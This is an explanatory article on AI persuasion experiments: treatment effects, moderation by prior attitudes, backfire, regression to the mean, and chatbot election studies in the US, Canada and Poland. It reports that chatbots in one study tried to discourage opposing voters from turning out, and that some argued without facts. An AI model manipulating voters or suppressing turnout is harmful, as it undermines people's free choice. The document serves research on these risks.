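# How prior beliefs, partisanship and trust in AI affect measured AI persuasion

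## What AI persuasion experiments measure, and three ways prior attitudes can matter

AI persuasion is the change in a person's beliefs or preferences caused by a conversation with an AI system or a message from one. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text and write replies to users. Political scientists, psychologists, AI companies and government institutes measure this influence, largely because a system that can persuade people around the clock at little cost could influence elections or aid fraud. Such conversations can also do good, for instance by talking someone out of a false belief.

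Most of these experiments summarize their results as one number, the average change in opinion. But most people already have some view on topics like immigration or the minimum wage, and a common reply to worries about AI persuasion is that these prior attitudes outweigh any effect a chatbot can have. That reply can mean at least three different things, and one of them can be true while the others are false.

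### The standard experiment

AI persuasion experiments now tend to share a common design. A good recent example is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and several universities. The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant first rated three statements about a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and the mean of the three ratings is that person's prior attitude.

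Software then randomly assigned the participant to either a partner who would argue for the policy or a control conversation, in which ChatGPT-4o discussed a neutral, non-political topic. Some of the persuaders were human because the study compared people with AI. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, each made up of one message from the participant and one reply. The median persuasive conversation took six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards, the participant rated the same three statements again.

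The change between people's first and second ratings does not isolate the chatbot's effect, because ratings can also change for other reasons. People have had time to think, they may guess what the researchers hope for, and those with extreme first answers tend to move back towards the middle (regression to the mean). Researchers therefore compare the treatment group with a control group. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in prior attitude, party, age and everything else, so these other changes should affect both similarly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defined the persuasive effect as the difference in mean final opinion between the two groups.

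Some numbers in this literature do not have that form. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, reported that a chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points in their control group. That group also talked to the persuasive chatbot, but without a label telling people about the AI. This is the right comparison for a study of labels, but the 12.6 points are a before-and-after change and should not appear in a table with effects that other teams measured against a neutral chat.

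*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) shows why the control group matters. About three quarters of its 4,088 American participants discussed policy proposals with a language model, and the rest talked to one about travel. Opinions in the policy group spread further apart between the first and second ratings. This increase was statistically significant on its own, but it was not significantly larger than the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Without that comparison, the result could have been taken as evidence that chatbots polarise people.

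Studies also use different control conditions, which changes what the measured effect includes. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), the control group watched an unrelated video. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), participants spoke aloud with a model about feminism, while the control group recorded a short statement of their own views on it. This comparison removes the effect of putting one's opinion into words, while a comparison with an unrelated video does not.

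### From one average to effects within groups

These experiments estimate the average treatment effect, which is the mean difference in outcome that the treatment causes across everyone in the study. Researchers can't observe the effect on a single person, because each person either has the persuasive conversation or doesn't, so they can only estimate averages over groups.

A conditional average treatment effect is the same difference measured only among people who share a trait, such as strong opposition to a policy. A trait along which the effect varies is called a moderator. Researchers have to measure it before the treatment, because the conversation might change people's answers and so move them from one group to another.

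A single equation holds all of this:

post = a + b·treatment + c·prior + d·(treatment × prior)

Here "post" is the final rating, "prior" is the first rating, and "treatment" is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control group. The last term is the interaction. The equation follows the one in *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide from EGAP, a research network on governance and politics. The guide's example is a job-training programme whose effect on earnings may differ between people with and without a scholarship. In our equation, prior attitude replaces the scholarship.

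Take a person with some given prior. Write the equation with treatment = 1, write it again with treatment = 0, and subtract. What remains is

effect = b + d·prior

and c has vanished. It describes how closely final opinions follow first opinions, and that holds in both groups, so it cancels. However large c may be, it has no bearing on how far the conversation moves anyone.

As the equation stands, b is the effect on a person whose prior is zero, the most extreme opponent on the scale, and a sample may contain nobody like that. Researchers therefore usually measure each prior by how far it is above or below the sample's average. A person with an average prior then has the value 0, the d terms cancel out across the sample, and b is the average treatment effect, which is what b means from here on.

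Experimenters can randomly assign conversations, but not prior attitudes. People who oppose immigration, for example, differ from supporters in age, party, education and much else. EGAP therefore treats an interaction like d as a description of who responds more, not as proof that the prior attitude causes the difference.

The main analysis in many papers omits d, the coefficient on the product of assigned group and prior rating. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) model the final rating using the prior rating, the issue, the assigned group and a few technical terms. Because assignment was random, omitting d does not bias the estimated average effect, and the team tested moderators separately. But the headline figure from such a model is by construction a single effect for everyone.

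### Three meanings of "prior attitudes swamp the effect"

The claim that prior attitudes matter may mean that they predict final opinions far better than the treatment does, so c in the equation is large. This is nearly always true of opinions and not very surprising. If people say what they think of a tax and a chatbot then argues with half of them for fifteen minutes, their first answers will still be the best predictor of their final ones. Researchers rely on this. The 2025 team adjusted for prior attitudes to make their estimates more precise, which works only if those attitudes account for much of the variation in final ratings.

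The same words may instead mean that prior attitudes change the size of the effect, so that a conversation which moves an undecided person does not move a committed opponent. This claim is about d, and it needs separate evidence because d cannot be inferred from c. Opponents might move less than others because they resist, or more because they have further to go and have heard fewer of the arguments.

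Prior attitudes may also affect who has the conversation in the first place. People who dislike a cause may never open a chat with a bot that promotes it. No coefficient in the equation can capture this, since the experiment pays its participants to take part. Chen and colleagues borrow the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it, and note that almost all research on AI persuasion had measured only acceptance. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that differences in exposure usually matter more than differences in persuasiveness. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Neither work shows that prior attitudes determine who encounters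 persuasive AI, which would require field evidence.

### Two invented experiments with the same average

Suppose a study has equal numbers of opponents, undecided people and supporters of a policy, whose support for it starts at 20, 50 and 80. A chatbot argues for the policy. For simplicity, the control group's views do not change, and everyone with the same starting view responds alike.

| Group | Prior | Final, control | Final, experiment A | Final, experiment B |
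|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 20 | 20 | 26 (+6) | 32 (+12) |
| Undecided | 50 | 50 | 56 (+6) | 56 (+6) |
| Supporters | 80 | 80 | 86 (+6) | 80 (0) |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 56 (+6) | 56 (+6) |

In experiment A, b is 6, c is 1 and d is 0. Supporters end up 60 points above opponents, which is ten times the 6 points by which the chatbot moved people. If half the participants are in the control group, prior attitudes account for 98.5% of the variance in final ratings and the conversation for the remaining 1.5%. A newspaper could fairly report that prior attitudes affected final ratings much more than the chatbot did. But the chatbot moved people who had made up their minds exactly as far as everybody else, so it would be wrong to report that it failed with them.

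Experiment B has the same b and c, but d is −0.2, so the effect shrinks by two points for every ten additional points of prior support. Opponents move by 12 points and supporters not at all, which narrows the gap between the two camps from 60 points to 48. (If the priors are not re-centred before the equation is fitted, b comes out as 16, the effect on an imaginary person whose prior is zero.) If d is +0.2 instead, supporters gain 12 points and opponents stay put, so the gap grows to 72. An abstract would describe all three versions as having "a six-point average effect".

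### What b alone would hide from a risk assessor

Suppose someone at an AI company or a government institute has to judge how dangerous a persuasive model is and knows only that b is 6.

If experiment A describes reality, this person has the right effect for every group but still cannot say how many people would change sides. A six-point shift moves the undecided past the midpoint but leaves the opponents, at 26, firmly opposed. In a country with no undecided voters, the same shift would change nobody's side. A large c therefore matters to the consequences of persuasion because it determines where people start, even though it has no influence on the effect. It matters even more when researchers reduce the scale to a yes or a no. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) counted any support for a policy as 1 and opposition or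 indifference as 0. On a measure like that, experiment A would show a very large effect among the undecided and none among the rest.

If experiment B is closer to the truth, b also won't predict the average effect for any audience with a different mix of opinions. The same chatbot would have an average effect of 9.6 points in an audience of 70% opponents, 20% undecided and 10% supporters, but only 2.4 points if the shares of opponents and supporters were swapped.

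Comparisons between studies have this problem too. In the second experiment of Chen, Kalla and Le, the chatbot always argued against the view the participant had just given, so everyone it tried to persuade initially opposed its position. Their average is therefore a conditional average treatment effect for opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned issues at random in 2025, with the model's stance fixed in advance, so their average covers people on all sides. It was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among those who disagreed at the start. The choice of issues also affects the average. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked 60 issues on which earlier participants had been relatively easy to persuade. If an assessor ranks models by b across such studies, the ranking may reflect differences in audiences and topics rather than in the models.

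Prior attitudes can also affect who starts a conversation. Suppose each of the three groups contains 100,000 people, and 1% of opponents, 2% of the undecided and 6% of supporters start a chat. That makes 9,000 conversations. With the constant effect of experiment A, average opinion across all 300,000 people rises by 0.18 points. With the effects of experiment B, it rises by only 0.08 points, because two thirds of the conversations are with supporters, whose opinions the chatbot does not change. With the sign of d reversed, it rises by 0.28 points, and most of that rise comes from supporters becoming more certain. These exposure rates are invented, like the rest of the example, and the calculation assumes that people who choose to chat respond like people who are paid to do so in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that people who would not opt into such conversations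 may respond differently.

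## Why the same message can appear to work differently on different people

The two invented experiments above differ only in d, the coefficient that makes an effect grow or shrink with prior attitude. Several theories of how people process political information imply different things about d. For a message that argues for a policy, opponents move less than supporters if d is positive and more if it is negative.

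### Four theories and what they predict

Motivated reasoning is the theory behind most predictions of resistance. It holds that people process information with a goal, which may be to get the right answer or to protect an answer they already like. Someone protecting an answer who reads an argument for a tax they oppose will look for flaws in it and think of reasons against it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, write that this effort can shrink the effect of a message, cancel it or reverse it. All three outcomes mean a positive d. When the effect reverses, opponents also end up further from the message's position than if they had never seen it, which researchers call backfire or backlash.

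In Bayesian updating, a person starts with a prior belief about a claim. When they meet new evidence, they estimate how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false, then multiply their prior odds by the ratio of the first probability to the second. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019 draft; published 2022) gives the example of climate sceptics who put the chance that climate change is real at 1%. They think scientists would report warming almost regardless of the truth, with probability 0.99 if climate change is real and 0.98 if it isn't, so a report of warming moves them only to 1.01%.

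These sceptics barely change their minds because they distrust the source, so the report hardly counts as evidence to them, and because they are nearly certain, so even good evidence would leave them doubtful. If they started out giving warming a 1% chance and thought the report ten times likelier in a warming world than in one that isn't warming, they would still reach only about 9%, while someone who started at 50% would reach 91%.

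In a common Bayesian model of beliefs about a quantity, people take a weighted average of their own estimate and the evidence, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose the evidence points to 80 on a 100-point scale. A person at 20 who weights both equally moves to 50, but one who is three times as sure of their own view moves only to 35. A person at 60 who weights both equally moves to 70. When people are equally confident, those furthest from the evidence therefore move most, which makes d negative. If people at the extremes are also the most confident, the largest effects may be somewhere in the middle, and a linear interaction term can miss that.

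Coppock's thesis, persuasion in parallel, is that people of all parties and opinions update in the same direction and by about the same amount, so d should be close to zero. The strong form of the thesis is that the effect is exactly the same for everyone, which Coppock calls trivially easy to falsify because a large enough experiment will find some difference between any two groups. The weak form is only that the same information does not have a positive effect on one group and a negative effect on another. The effects are usually small, about five percentage points for an op-ed or video advertisement, for example, and only a third to a half of that remains after ten days.

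John Zaller's receive-accept-sample model emphasises political awareness. People who pay little attention to politics seldom receive a message, and people who pay a lot of attention know enough to reject one that conflicts with their views, so those in between change most. When a survey asks for their opinion, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind (the "sample" step). But the experiments that Chen and colleagues criticise for measuring only acceptance deliver the message to everyone, so the least attentive people should move most, and a strong prior attitude should matter mainly in people who also know a lot about politics.

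### Backfire and parallel movement in earlier experiments

Nyhan and Reifler (2008) gave people mock news articles that contained a politician's misleading claim, with or without a correction. Corrections often failed to reduce the false belief in the group most inclined to hold it, and in several cases they increased it. In the best-known case, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found.

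Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for more cases of backfire in five experiments with over 10,100 participants and 52 issues. They found none, even on the polarised issues where one would most expect it. Mind Hacks' blog post about the work, *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), reports that corrections had a significant effect on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Strong ideology may have made people a little harder to correct, but the number of significant results also depends on how many people are in each group, so these percentages reveal little about the size of the effects.

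Coppock describes an experiment in which people read an op-ed by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. One sample came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the other consisted of journalists, lawyers and other people with jobs close to policymaking. Without the op-ed, Democrats and Republicans were more than one point apart on a seven-point scale in the first sample and about 2.5 points apart in the second. The op-ed moved both parties by between half a point and a point in both samples.

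Guess and Coppock (2018) searched for backlash more systematically in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* They ran three experiments and split each sample by the views people had given in an earlier survey. In the first, soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, Americans saw charts from a fictitious study for or against gun control, or no charts. The second used videos about the minimum wage. In the third, people with clear views on the death penalty read two invented research reports on whether it reduces crime. Of the 24 estimated effects on supporters and opponents, 23 were in the direction of the information. The exception was smaller than its standard error.

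This is good evidence that backfire is rare, but it doesn't establish that the effects are equal. In the death-penalty experiment, switching from two unfavourable reports to two favourable ones would move supporters by 0.68 points on a seven-point attitude scale and opponents by only 0.23. The same people were also asked whether the death penalty reduces crime, and on that question the same switch would move both groups by about one point.

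Group averages can also conceal backfire among individuals. If a message moves most opponents up by five points and a few down by ten, the average opponent still moves up. Guess and Coppock call their design asymmetric because it can reveal backlash but cannot rule it out. They also checked whether the messages spread people's answers further apart, as they would if some people moved up and others down. They found some sign of a wider spread in the minimum-wage experiment, but it could equally mean that everyone moved in the intended direction and some moved further.

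These experiments leave out group cues, which are messages that tell people which side their own party or group is on. Coppock excludes them on purpose. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the finished book, the political scientist John Sides asked how much of politics is left without these cues.

### Why unequal effects do not prove motivated reasoning

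If an experiment finds that opponents of a policy change their views less than supporters, motivated reasoning would explain it, but so would Bayesian updating by people who trust the source to different degrees. Coppock shows that the Bayesian model can accommodate any effect, including backfire, because it puts no limits on what people think about the evidence. For example, someone who believes that NASA faked the moon landing can see footage of a rocket launch as exactly what a faker would broadcast, and become more convinced of the hoax.

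The behaviour that researchers usually take as a sign of motivated reasoning has the same problem. People do rate studies that contradict their beliefs as worse, and they spend more effort attacking those studies. Coppock works through a case in which this happens without any motive. A climate sceptic thinks that only 5% of studies are good. The sceptic also thinks that a good study has a 1% chance of finding that climate change is real, and a bad one has a 95% chance. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should think a study has about a 0.05% chance of being good if it finds that climate change is real, and a 51% chance if it finds that climate change is a hoax. These are terrible beliefs, but the calculation doesn't involve a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Ziva Kunda, whose 1990 essay made the case for motivated reasoning, opened it by admitting that critics could reinterpret all the research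 on it in this way.

Equal effects don't settle whether people engage in motivated reasoning, either. The political scientist Larry Bartels argued in 2002 that people who see the same evidence and interpret it the same way should eventually agree. On that view, Democrats and Republicans who keep moving in parallel are showing signs of partisan bias. Coppock uses much the same pattern to argue against theories of motivated reasoning that predict backfire. Andrew Little, who works on formal models of motivated reasoning, said in the 2023 discussion that it will often weaken the effect of information and may be why the two sides fail to converge, but that the models don't easily produce backfire. Another critic, Jamie Druckman, noted that the experiments in Coppock's book neither measure nor manipulate motives, so they can't show that nobody reasons this way. The absence of backfire is therefore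 evidence against one strong prediction of the theory, but not against the rest of it.

Some of the older evidence also has a simpler weakness. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported in 2006 that people's views on gun control became more extreme after they read arguments from both sides. But the participants chose what to read, mostly picking arguments from their own side, and there was no control group. Coppock points out that everyone may have moved towards the arguments they read.

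To separate motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating, a researcher would have to change people's motives and hold everything else fixed. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tried something close to this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They warned randomly chosen participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and people who got the strongest warning argued back more. That fits motivated reasoning well, but a warning about bias would also give a Bayesian good reason to discount what ChatGPT said next.

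### Regression to the mean

All of this assumes that the difference between groups is real. Measurement can create a difference between groups that respond to a message in the same way, or hide a real one. A randomised control group removes the distortion from regression to the mean, but not the other three problems below, which come from the ends of the scale, its units and the choice of participants.

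Survey answers contain some chance. A person may misread a question, or be in an unusual mood, or waver between two numbers. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people, and it runs from 0 to 1. If reliability is 0.8 and the average answer is 50, people who first answer 90 will on average answer

50 + 0.8 × (90 − 50) = 82

the next time, although nobody has tried to persuade them. Some of them gave 90 partly by chance, and the chance part does not repeat itself. People who first answered 10 come back at 18 for the same reason.

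Now suppose that a message raises everyone's support by exactly six points.

| First answer | Second answer, control | Second answer, treated | Change from first answer, treated | Effect against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 24 | +14 | +6 |
| 50 | 50 | 56 | +6 | +6 |
| 90 | 82 | 88 | −2 | +6 |

Without the control group, this message seems to work very well on opponents and to backfire on supporters. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, warn that most research in their field pays too little attention to this problem. In medicine, too, patients often join a trial when their symptoms are at their worst, and many would have improved anyway, as *Could Cognitive Behavioural Therapy Be an Effective Treatment for Long COVID* explains. Researchers in both fields can correct for this with a control group.

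A control group cancels the drift only if researchers compare treated and control participants who gave the same first answer. Even then, it doesn't remove the error in those first answers. In the example, people who said 90 have true support that averages 82. If the effect shrinks by 2 points for every 10 points of true support, it will appear to shrink by only 1.6 points for every 10 points of measured support. So noise in the prior attitude measure makes a real interaction look smaller than it is, even in a properly randomised study.

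Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, show how much apparent backfire can come from noise. In two experiments, participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. About half saw a correction after each first rating. In the first experiment, belief in an average claim rose by two points or more among 12.7% of the people who had seen it corrected. That could pass for backfire, except that it rose by as much among 24% of the people who had seen no correction. The first experiment did not assign people at random, but the second did, and the figures were about 14% and 25%. (The paper's text prints that pair the wrong way round.)

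Belief in a claim rose after a correction more often when ratings of that claim were less reliable. Differences in reliability accounted for 37% of the variance between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. How important people considered a claim made no significant difference, although theories of backfire suggest it should. Some people may have had no settled view of a claim, so low reliability does not necessarily mean the question was badly worded.

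### Ceilings

A supporter who already rates their agreement at 95 on a 100-point scale can gain at most 5 points. If a message is strong enough to move people by 10 points where the scale allows it, an undecided person goes from 50 to 60 and this supporter goes from 95 to 100, so the effect seems half as large for the supporter. Random assignment doesn't remove this limit, because people who start at 95 have the same 5 points of room in both the treatment and control groups.

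Guess and Coppock's minimum-wage experiment is a good example. The table compares people who watched two videos in favour of a higher minimum wage with people who watched one for and one against.

| Group by prior attitude | Support after mixed videos (1 to 7) | Effect of two favourable videos | Preferred wage after mixed videos | Effect of two favourable videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 2.97 | +0.86 | $6.89 | +$0.43 |
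| Moderates | 5.34 | +0.56 | $9.37 | +$1.88 |
| Proponents | 6.34 | +0.29 | $11.99 | +$1.31 |

On the support question, opponents moved three times as far as proponents, but proponents started only 0.66 of a point from the top of the scale. They covered 44% of that distance, while opponents covered 21% of theirs. On the wage question, where people could enter any amount up to $25, opponents moved least, though that estimate is imprecise (standard error $0.51). A researcher who had asked only the support question would have reported that the videos worked best on opponents, while one who had asked only the wage question might well have reported the opposite. The journal printed the wage results in both tables by mistake, although a figure in the same article plotted the correct support estimates. *Errata*, a later list of corrections, gives the missing support estimates.

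### The choice of scale

Effects can also look unequal even when nobody is close enough to the end of a scale to hit it. Percentages get harder to move as they approach 0 or 100, so many statistical models use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose a message multiplies everyone's odds of supporting a policy by 1.5. Everyone's log-odds shift by the same amount, but a group at 50% rises to 60%, while a group at 90% rises only to about 93%. Bayesians would also respond this way if they all agreed that the evidence was 1.5 times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false.

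Coppock gives two examples from opinion polls. Between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose by 30 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans. Relative to each party's starting level, however, it rose by 70% among Democrats and 90% among Republicans. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, approval of President Bush went from 88% to 98% among Republicans and from 30% to 81% among Democrats. The Democrats' shift was about five times as large in percentage points (51 against 10), but only about 1.2 times as large in log-odds. These are trends over time, not effects of a message, but the same arithmetic applies to experiments.

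The right units depend on the question, and a control group can't settle the choice because it only provides a second number in the same units. Percentage points are appropriate for estimating how many votes a message would win, regardless of how the message affects people's thinking. There is more reason to use log-odds when testing whether opponents are less open to evidence, and an interaction that disappears in log-odds probably shouldn't be trusted as a sign that they are.

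### Who gets into the study

Some studies of corrections admit only people who believe the false claim, since there is nothing to correct in anyone else. DiGiuseppe and Robison, for example, admitted people who agreed at least moderately with one of six misconceptions about economics. These participants had plenty of room on the response scale to move towards the correct view but little or none to move away from it, so the study could not have detected backfire in anyone who already agreed "a great deal".

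Selecting people by their first answer also guarantees some regression to the mean, because some of them gave a high belief rating partly by chance. Comparison with a control group that didn't talk to ChatGPT would remove this effect, but every group in this study did. The average before-and-after fall of 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale among people who got no warning therefore includes some regression to the mean.

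Even with a perfect control group, a study that includes only believers measures a correction's effect only on believers. Suppose a fifth of a population rates its belief in a false claim at 80 out of 100, the rest rate theirs at 10, and a correction halves everyone's belief. The average drop would be 40 points among believers but 12 points across the whole population. Both numbers are right, but comparing the 40 with the average effect in a persuasion study that admitted everybody would overstate how much better corrections work than arguments.

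## Experiments on candidates and policies: effects by party and initial opinion

Op-eds and videos usually move supporters and opponents of a policy in the same direction, though not always by the same amount. Chatbots could affect the two groups differently, because they can answer objections and adapt their arguments to each person's views. Several teams have run chatbot experiments that record each participant's party or initial opinion, and the most detailed results come from election campaigns.

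### Three elections and no neutral chatbot

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on three national elections and one state ballot question. The American election experiment had 2,306 participants: 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents. Before the 2024 presidential election, they rated their preference from 0 (strongly Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly Donald Trump) and their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100. Half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to their vote, and the other half picked the most important personal quality in a candidate. Everyone wrote about why their choice mattered and how the two candidates differed on it.

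Each participant then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. The chatbot had the participant's ratings and written answers, and it could search the web. It also tried to make its own candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely to vote. Afterwards, participants answered the main questions again.

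The Canadian experiment (1,530 participants) compared chatbots that argued for Mark Carney of the Liberal Party or Pierre Poilievre of the Conservative Party before the 2025 federal election. The Polish experiment (2,118 participants) did the same for Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki, the two leading candidates for president in 2025. Everyone in these two experiments discussed a policy issue, and the chatbots no longer tried to discourage opponents from voting. The team also varied how the chatbots argued. For example, one version in each country could not use facts and evidence. The figures below are for the standard version unless noted otherwise.

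None of the three election experiments had a neutral conversation as a control. The effect in each is the difference between people who talked with one candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the other's, so it combines the influence of two chatbots supporting opposing candidates.

### Prior preference against the choice of chatbot

In the American experiment, participants' initial ratings almost fully predicted their final ones. Lin and colleagues found that a difference of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average) in prior preference was associated with a difference of about 41 points in final preference. Talking to the pro-Trump chatbot rather than the pro-Harris one was associated with a difference of 2.9 points. The whole model accounts for 94% of the variance in final ratings (R² = 0.94), and a rough calculation from its coefficients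 suggests that which chatbot participants talked to accounts for about 0.1%.

The interaction (d in the equation from the first section) is only 0.8 points per standard deviation. The gap between the two chatbots' audiences is therefore about 2.1 points for people one standard deviation below the average, which is the Harris side, and 3.7 points for people one standard deviation above it.

| Election | Final preference per standard deviation of prior | Difference between the two chatbots | Interaction (95% interval) | Difference one standard deviation below / above average | R² |
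|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40.9 | 2.9 | 0.8 (0.0 to 1.5) | 2.1 / 3.7 | 0.94 |
| Canada | 32.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.7) | 8.9 / 11.2 | 0.80 |
| Poland | 31.7 | 9.9 | 2.1 (−1.3 to 5.6) | 7.8 / 12.1 | 0.79 |

In the American data, the typical committed voter ends up about as committed after talking to the chatbot as before. For someone one standard deviation on the Harris side, the model predicts a final rating of 1.7 after the pro-Harris chatbot and 3.8 after the pro-Trump one. For someone equally far on the Trump side, the predictions are 83.6 and 87.3.

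People who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who talked to the pro-Trump one. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their feelings towards the two parties, which participants also rated before and after the conversation.

In Canada and Poland, the gap between the chatbots was more than three times as large, and prior preference predicted final preference less well. Three elections are too few to support a firm conclusion. A plausible explanation is that Americans already knew more about Trump and Harris than Canadians and Poles did about their candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. If so, familiarity both makes opinions more stable and weakens the effect of messages, which could make it look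 as if a large c caused a small b.

The interactions in Canada and Poland are not statistically significant, but the intervals around them are too wide to show that the effect was the same for everyone. The Canadian interval is compatible with a gap between the chatbots that is anywhere from 3 points smaller to about 7 points larger on the Poilievre side than on the Carney side.

In Poland, the interaction differed between chatbots running on a GPT model from OpenAI and those running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With GPT, it was 6.2 (p = 0.019), so the gap between the two candidates' chatbots went from about 1 point on the Trzaskowski side to about 14 on the Nawrocki side. With DeepSeek, it was slightly negative. The Polish result may well be chance, because this comparison included only 523 people and the GPT interaction in Canada was 2.7 and not significant.

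Even the American interaction is borderline (p = 0.038). In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (the article's title at the time), an anonymous referee complained that several results of about this strength would not remain significant after a correction for the number of tests. Lin and colleagues later added a correction that limits the share of false positives, and the interaction was still significant.

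### Why two opposed chatbots can hide a difference

In the first section, a negative d meant that opponents of the chatbot's position moved further than supporters. The interaction in these election experiments doesn't have that meaning, because everyone who opposes one chatbot's position supports the other's.

Take the invented experiment B again, but replace its neutral control group with people who meet a mirror-image chatbot that argues against the policy.

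| Group | Chatbot for the policy | Chatbot against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the policy | +12 | 0 | 12 |
| Undecided | +6 | −6 | 12 |
| Supporters of the policy | 0 | −12 | 12 |

Each chatbot's effect depends heavily on prior attitude, but the difference between the chatbots is 12 points for everybody, so a regression on these data would find an interaction of exactly zero. An interaction close to zero in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments could therefore mean either that everyone responds equally to each chatbot or that only opponents respond. It does rule out that people at one end of the political scale are much harder to influence overall than people at the other end.

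Lin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed candidate preferences mostly among people who initially opposed its candidate. That is probably right, if only because of ceiling effects. But without a neutral group, the evidence has to come from changes between the first and second ratings, and regression to the mean affects those changes.

An R² of 0.94 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.97 between first and second ratings. If the spread of ratings stays the same, people should drift back towards the average by about 3% of their distance from it. Someone who starts 40 points away would drift 1.2 points, which is about two fifths of the 2.9-point gap between the chatbots. A Harris supporter who drifts that far towards the middle will seem to have been persuaded by the pro-Trump chatbot, or to have resisted the pro-Harris one.

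A more striking case comes from the Polish experiment, where Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski after talking to a pro-Nawrocki chatbot that avoided facts. The supplement to the article states that the chatbot caused this. It may have, but supporters' ratings could also drift towards the average without any backfire. Ratings in Poland were less stable, with a correlation of roughly 0.89 between first and second answers, so the expected drift is 11% of the distance from the average, or 3.3 points for a supporter who starts 30 points above it.

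Nai and Vargiu, two political communication researchers who refereed the article, pointed out another problem: a single scale from Harris to Trump forces people to rate the candidates relative to each other. A rating of 50 could come from someone who likes both equally, dislikes both equally or isn't interested. These people might respond to a chatbot quite differently, but an analysis by prior preference groups them together.

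In exploratory analyses, Lin and colleagues used an algorithm to look for traits that the effect varied with. It searched 19 traits in Canada, including prior preference, and almost the same list in Poland. The most important trait in Canada was trust in AI, and in Poland it was age. But these searches used the same gap between opposed chatbots, so they could also miss a difference between opponents and supporters.

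### Getting supporters to vote

A campaign can also gain votes by persuading its own supporters to turn out. The American results on likelihood of voting look quite different from those on candidate preference. The table compares supporters who talked to their own candidate's chatbot with supporters who talked to the other candidate's, and splits them by whether they had already put their likelihood of voting at 100%.

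| Group | All | First answer below 100% | First answer 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | +2.2 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Harris supporters | +2.1 | +5.2 | +0.5 |

More than half of each camp had answered 100%, and the effects on them are close to zero. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, and there is little doubt that they are right. Nobody can rise above 100%, so the small positive numbers in the last column must mean that people who talked to the other side's chatbot lowered their answers slightly more than people who talked to their own side's.

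The average of about two points therefore describes neither group well. The estimates of 4 or 5 points are the relevant ones for judging how far a chatbot can mobilise wavering supporters, but they are uncertain (the interval for Trump supporters runs from 1.2 to 6.9), and the team chose the split after seeing the data.

The attempt to discourage the opposing candidate's supporters from voting seems to have failed. Likelihood of voting rose by 0.4 points among Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot and by 0.2 points among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris one, but neither change was significant. Comparison with a neutral group could have shown whether these people would otherwise have become more likely to vote.

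Lin and colleagues found that the share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and that the rise was about the same among supporters of both candidates. They suggest that some opponents changed their preference, while some supporters who hadn't planned to vote decided to do so. The chatbot could therefore have had a similar effect on both groups' vote choice while affecting their preferences and their intention to vote differently.

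The chatbots mobilised supporters less consistently in Poland and Canada. In Poland, the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot raised his supporters' likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with the pro-Nawrocki chatbot, but the pro-Nawrocki chatbot had no significant effect on Nawrocki's supporters. In Canada, neither chatbot had a significant effect on its candidate's supporters.

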